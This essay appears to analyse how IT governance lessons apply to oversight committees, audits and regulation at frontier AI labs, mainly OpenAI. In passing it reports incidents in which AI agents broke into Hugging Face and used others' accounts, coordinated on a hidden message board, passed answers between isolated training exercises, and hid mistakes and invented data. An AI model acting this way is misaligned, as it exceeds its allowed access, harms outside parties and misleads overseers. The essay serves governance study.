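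The three companies have different oversight structures, and all three had incidents within a few months, so the incidents give no good reason to prefer one structure over another. A count of incidents also does not show which lab is safest, because the count depends on whether a lab looks for them. OpenAI found further cases of its models using other people's accounts when it searched its records after the Hugging Face intrusion, and a lab that had not searched would have had fewer to disclose.

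## How far do the lessons of IT governance apply to frontier AI?

OpenAI's incidents resemble ordinary IT failures in several ways, including lost warnings and pressure to meet a release date. But most IT governance research concerns companies whose systems were slower, better understood and dangerous mainly to the company itself. Labs differ from those companies in at least six ways. Five of these differences make the IT record too optimistic a guide to oversight at a lab, and one makes it too pessimistic.

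### Fast incidents and unfinished models

Committees that decide each case as it comes up would work less well for frontier AI than the IT record suggests, because they can have much less time to act. TSB's directors had months to reconsider their plan, whereas OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face three days after they got back onto the internet in July. An S&P 500 board meets about seven times a year, so if its meetings were evenly spaced, it would have had about a 6% chance of meeting in those three days.

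But speed explains less of the July failure than this suggests. An OpenAI team had noticed the agents' message board 46 days before the intrusion, and a board of directors with the usual schedule would have had about a 90% chance of meeting in that time. If nobody told the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) about the message board, more frequent meetings would not have helped.

Reviews just before a launch also protect less against AI failures than the IT record suggests. TSB's new system could not lock out millions of customers until the bank moved them onto it, but a model can misbehave while it is still in training. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes models that used an internal software store to pass answers between training exercises that should have been separate. Others tried to hide mistakes and invented missing data during the training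 of GPT-5.6 Sol. A committee that reviews only finished models would learn of such behaviour too late to prevent it. However, a lab can stop a training run and start again, provided that nothing has left its network, whereas TSB could not move its customers back.

### Outsiders and rivals

Directors who protect shareholders have a reason to prevent breaches and outages that cost the company money. But a lab's shareholders would bear only part of the harm from an AI disaster. They do lose money when a product embarrasses the company. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, notes that Alphabet lost $100 billion in market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. Those mistakes did little harm to anyone else, so share prices are a poor measure of danger to the public. IT governance research therefore overstates how well boards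 will oversee frontier AI where directors answer mainly to shareholders. OpenAI's directors must consider only the company's mission when they decide about safety, which should reduce this problem if they follow the rule.

Competition makes delay harder too. TSB and the managers of Canada's Phoenix payroll system rushed to meet dates they had set themselves. A lab that waits may also see a rival release a better model. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that this defeats voluntary restraint, because each lab does better by continuing whether or not the others stop. Sam Altman seems to recognise the problem. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that at a staff meeting in September he discussed coordinating a pause with rival labs, though agreement may be difficult.

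The argument is too strong as a description of 2026, since OpenAI unilaterally paused some training in August and held back a finished model in September. But the August pause lasted only two weeks. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that major models came out about every 110 days, which makes the pause roughly an eighth of a release cycle. No lab is known to have accepted a delay long enough to lose its lead. The IT record may be a fair guide to short delays but is probably too optimistic a guide to long ones.

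Even a lab with excellent oversight can't protect people from its competitors. One expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, points out that reckless development at any AI organisation threatens the employees of all the others.

### Experts who disagree, and experts on the payroll

TSB's tests had pass marks, and a consultancy could use the results to forecast when testing would end. No comparable test shows whether an advanced model will escape human control. Christiano thinks AI research could become fully automated in several months to several years, and he describes his estimates of the risk of catastrophe as subjective beliefs not based on a precise model. Other researchers think the risks are overblown. A manager who wants to go ahead can therefore probably find a qualified person who agrees, and the IT record is too optimistic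 a guide to whether a committee can settle the matter.

Experts disagree about what went wrong in 2026. Fried and Sabin report that prominent technologists, including Anthropic's chief executive, fear the Hugging Face intrusion was only the beginning. Many security experts reply that basic controls could have prevented many of the incidents. Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, blames both weak controls and models that improved faster than the company expected. Both sides want basic controls, so a committee can ask whether those controls are working without first resolving the dispute.

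The IT record probably understates the technical expertise available for overseeing frontier AI. Most companies have no director who has worked in cybersecurity, whereas the SSC includes a professor of machine learning and an alignment researcher. About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI, according to trial coverage carried by techyes (2026). Objections from their colleagues delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, so staff expertise can affect decisions. But nearly all of these experts work for the managers whom the committee is supposed to check, as the IT experts at EuroBank did. Their expertise helps if managers listen to them, or if they can reach someone who can overrule the managers.

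### Prediction 1: labs will strengthen oversight mainly after incidents

Despite these differences, the IT record supports five predictions that events by the end of 2029 could prove wrong. One of them is based on companies that raised their boards' IT competence after system failures or rewrote their audit committees' duties after breaches. Banks did something similar. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how a popular model of risk management spread rapidly after the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008.

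The labs mostly fit the pattern so far. After the July intrusion, OpenAI expanded its monitoring, set up a process for disclosing incidents and let in outside assessors. But the SSC gained its power to halt releases before the intrusion, and OpenAI had written its rule about pausing work on the most dangerous models by the end of 2023.

The prediction that oversight grows stronger after incidents is too easy to confirm, because incidents have become so common that almost any change will soon follow one. If serious incidents happened at random twice a year, about 39% of all dates would fall in the three months after an incident. A fair test would list every change that gives a lab's overseers more power, staff or information, then calculate the share made within three months after an incident. The prediction is wrong if that share is no higher than chance would produce.

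### Prediction 2: a new committee will raise reported incidents before it lowers actual ones

The basis is the weak evidence that firms with new technology committees report more breaches at first and fewer later.

OpenAI's new disclosure process is a partial example. Any employee can flag a suspected incident, and the company promises to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. OpenAI announced the process in September along with six incidents, the earliest from the previous October. The number of reported incidents therefore jumped in one day, although the misbehaviour occurred over many months. But a disclosure process isn't a committee, and there is no good evidence yet that actual incidents have fallen.

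Outside assessors could measure the actual rate by examining the same number of randomly chosen agent sessions every quarter, using the same methods. Labs would also have to divide their reported incidents by the amount of agent activity, because more agents will produce more incidents even if the agents behave no worse. The prediction is wrong if the adjusted number of reports doesn't rise in the year after a lab creates a committee, or if the rate the assessors measure hasn't fallen two years later.

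### Prediction 3: committees without their own experts and staff will rarely change decisions

The basis here is the interviews with non-expert directors, who relied on the security chiefs they supervised, and cases such as EuroBank.

The SSC is a partial counterexample. It had four members in November 2025, according to Fortune (2025), and no known staff of its own. Yet its chair says it has delayed several models. The chair is an expert, so this suggests that one knowledgeable member can partly make up for a lack of staff.

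Few similar committees exist for comparison. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies on how clearly their published rules provide for oversight by a board risk committee. OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored 90%, Anthropic scored 25%, and the other nine scored 10% or less. These scores measure written commitments, so a company could score 90% even if its committee has never changed what the company does.

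In a study of the minutes of Israeli boards, the boards wholly or partly rejected 2.5% of the chief executive's proposals. The prediction would look wrong if a lab's committee changed, delayed or stopped more than 10% of the decisions it reviewed, despite having neither technical experts nor full-time staff. Dated drafts would also have to show that managers had not already planned those changes.

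### Prediction 4: early warnings will stop below board level

This is based on research into how people soften bad news and on cases such as TSB's lost caveats. At OpenAI, news of the agents' message board did not reach even the leaders of the July response. Employees' concerns about monitoring did reach executives, but there is no public evidence that those concerns went further.

The new disclosure process may not change this. Fried and Sabin report that employees who want to disclose an incident but are overruled can take the matter to senior leadership. Executives would still decide what the directors hear. Transluce can avoid this problem by complaining directly to the SSC, but so far it has that right only as part of a six-week pilot.

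To test this prediction, assessors could take a random sample of all warnings severe enough for the lab's own rules to require a pause, including false alarms, and record who heard each one and when. Looking only at incidents would miss warnings that reached the board and prevented an incident. The prediction is wrong if a board committee heard about most of the sampled warnings within two weeks.

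### Prediction 5: reviewers will delay more often than they cancel, and matter most before work starts

Only 2% of TechStat sessions at US agencies ended a project, and about 3% of the projects in Britain's portfolio were closed early in a given year. Reviewers at the labs also seem to prefer delay to cancellation, since the SSC's two known formal requests were both for delays. In June, the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approve customers one at a time, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026).

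GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify because the reports differ. Beaumont reported that OpenAI was delaying the model, while CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* described a decision not to release it. If a lab drops one version and releases a repaired successor, that should count as a delay, because the work continues.

The second half of the prediction rests mainly on the fact that an early review can save money that would already be spent by the time of a late one. The labs have produced little evidence either way. In August, OpenAI kept many workloads paused until it had moved them to more secure systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. The move changed the conditions in which the models would run, whereas a review just before release can't change how a model behaved in training.

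The first half is wrong if labs cancel more models and training runs than they delay. The second half is wrong if runs that needed approval before starting have as many serious incidents as equally risky runs that did not need it.

### Three lines of defence

Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes that labs copy the model that spread after the financial crisis. It divides responsibility for risk among three groups, which it calls lines:

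- The first line does the work and manages its risks. At a lab, this means the heads of research projects and products.
- The second line advises the first and challenges its decisions. It usually consists of the risk, legal and compliance teams.
- The third line is internal audit, a team that is independent of management. It checks the other two and reports to the board.

The main benefit should be that fewer risks fall between teams, as the message board did at OpenAI.

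Many companies use the model. In a 2015 survey of internal auditors, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it, and a 2021 survey in Austria, Germany and Switzerland found that 96% of financial institutions used it. Yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the model reduces risk, and acknowledges that the case for using it at AI companies is theoretical. The model's popularity is weak evidence that it works, because banks probably adopted it on regulators' recommendation.

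Critics also argue that sharing responsibility for a risk among several people leaves no one responsible for it, and that the second line may see only what the first line chooses to show. TSB had a version of all three lines and still launched a system that was not ready. Schuett replies that a company can implement the model badly. This is true, but if supporters can explain every failure this way, the model is hard to test.

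### An internal auditor for labs

The evidence for internal audit is better than the evidence for the full model. Schuett cites studies that link internal audit to stronger controls, less fraud and better information security. In a survey of 37 German multinationals that compared units of the same company, managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones. Comparing units within a company removes many differences between companies, but the survey still measured managers' opinions of risk. None of this research was on frontier labs.

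Schuett argues for an internal auditor because part-time directors depend on executives for information. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, and the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that report. At a lab, auditors could check whether staff had skipped tests of some of a model's abilities, or had interpreted a worrying result too generously because they wanted to release the model. They could also receive complaints from employees who are afraid to go to their managers. Because the auditors work for the company, employees could show them confidential information that they could not share with an outsider.

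Gomez and colleagues describe three levels at which auditors could work:

| Level | What auditors would check | How quickly the findings go out of date | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Dangerous abilities, and whether safeguards block harmful answers | Quickly | High |
| System | Access controls, monitoring and response to incidents | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Who decides, how staff escalate concerns, and whether committees work | Slowest | Low |

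Labs already pay most attention to the model level, where outside evaluators test particular abilities. The July intrusion suggests that the system level deserves more attention. An auditor could have discovered that OpenAI had left its monitors off during dangerous tests without understanding how the agents reasoned. Few people know both auditing and frontier AI, but auditors with ordinary IT and security skills can do much of the system-level work.

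Annual audits could be too infrequent for frontier AI. On average, they would find a new weakness about six months after it appears, and a lab may release one or two major models in that time. Quarterly audits would cut the average to about six weeks but take up more of the safety teams' time. Schuett also warns that managers may find informal ways to influence auditors, and that audits could delay a release by weeks or months if they reveal serious flaws.

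Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must already do something close to internal audit. They must make someone responsible for checking how they manage the most serious risks and report the results to the board or an equivalent body. They can choose whether employees or outsiders do the checking.

### A line to the board and the power to halt

Safety staff could also report directly to the board. The nearest evidence comes from banks. Those with powerful risk managers tended to have smaller losses on their worst trading days, but that research measured the risk officer's rank and pay, not whether the officer reported to the directors. Keil's interviews include an audit manager whose warning led a board to cancel a dangerous system, which shows that a direct route can work. The argument for giving safety staff at labs such a route is still partly an analogy, and it depends on directors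 protecting the people who use the route.

There is even less evidence from IT or banking for granting authority to halt work immediately. The case for it rests mainly on the speed of the incidents, because an agent can break into another company before any committee can meet. OpenAI's new rule on pausing work after severe alerts is a partial step towards such authority.

If staff had this authority to order halts, committees of directors would instead decide in advance which signs require a halt, and later review both the halts and the cases where staff chose to continue. The committee should probably also have to approve a restart after the most serious alerts, since OpenAI's main mistake in July was to restart too soon.

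### Can internal oversight work without regulation?

One objection to voluntary oversight is that labs write their own safety commitments, choose how to test them and interpret the results, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out. The paper also argued in April that no institution could compel a lab to change, delay or withdraw a model, but since August the EU has been able to order a company to withdraw a model from its market (Constantin, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*, 2026). Withdrawing a product would not have stopped July's intrusion, however, because it came from tests inside OpenAI. In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed letting officials order the shutdown of models that endanger lives or the economy (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu).

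*Signals in the Noise* (2026) argues that self-governance is failing where it matters most, and that individual companies' ethics are not the cause. Many supporters of internal oversight would agree that it is not enough on its own. Schuett thinks labs should not "grade their own homework" and that regulation will eventually be necessary. In September, OpenAI asked Congress to require testing, independent assessment and incident reporting, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). A lab that fears losing to less careful rivals has a legitimate reason to want rules that bind them all. A large lab may also have a selfish reason, since *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) warns that only large labs may be able to afford to comply.

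The same proposal, which is modelled on financial regulation, lists several ways regulators can fail. Companies can hire former officials and influence the wording of rules. Labs may improve the figures the regulator measures without becoming safer, or hide their progress if stricter rules apply above a certain level of ability. A powerful regulator could also misuse its access to spy on labs or punish those that fall out of political favour.

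A law that only required every lab to have a safety committee would probably achieve little. Researchers found no evidence that legally required risk committees made banks safer, and US agencies largely ignored a law that required reviews of high-risk IT projects. Rules that require labs to disclose specific facts, or that let an outsider stop specific work, seem more promising if someone enforces them.

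Regulators also depend on labs' internal oversight, because they can act only on what they know. After the Hugging Face intrusion, members of Congress had to ask OpenAI to release its logs, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar. A lab with good monitoring and honest internal reports can give regulators more information.

Internal oversight can therefore sometimes work without regulation. OpenAI paused training under its own rules, and the SSC has delayed models, although its powers now rest partly on an agreement with two states. The critics' argument that it can't work is much more persuasive for a year-long pause. Directors would have to accept that their lab might fall far behind and that a rival could then build the same dangerous model. A law covering all the labs in one country would reduce these risks, but *The Tragedy of Productivity* predicts that such laws would fail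 too, because developers could move to countries with weaker rules.
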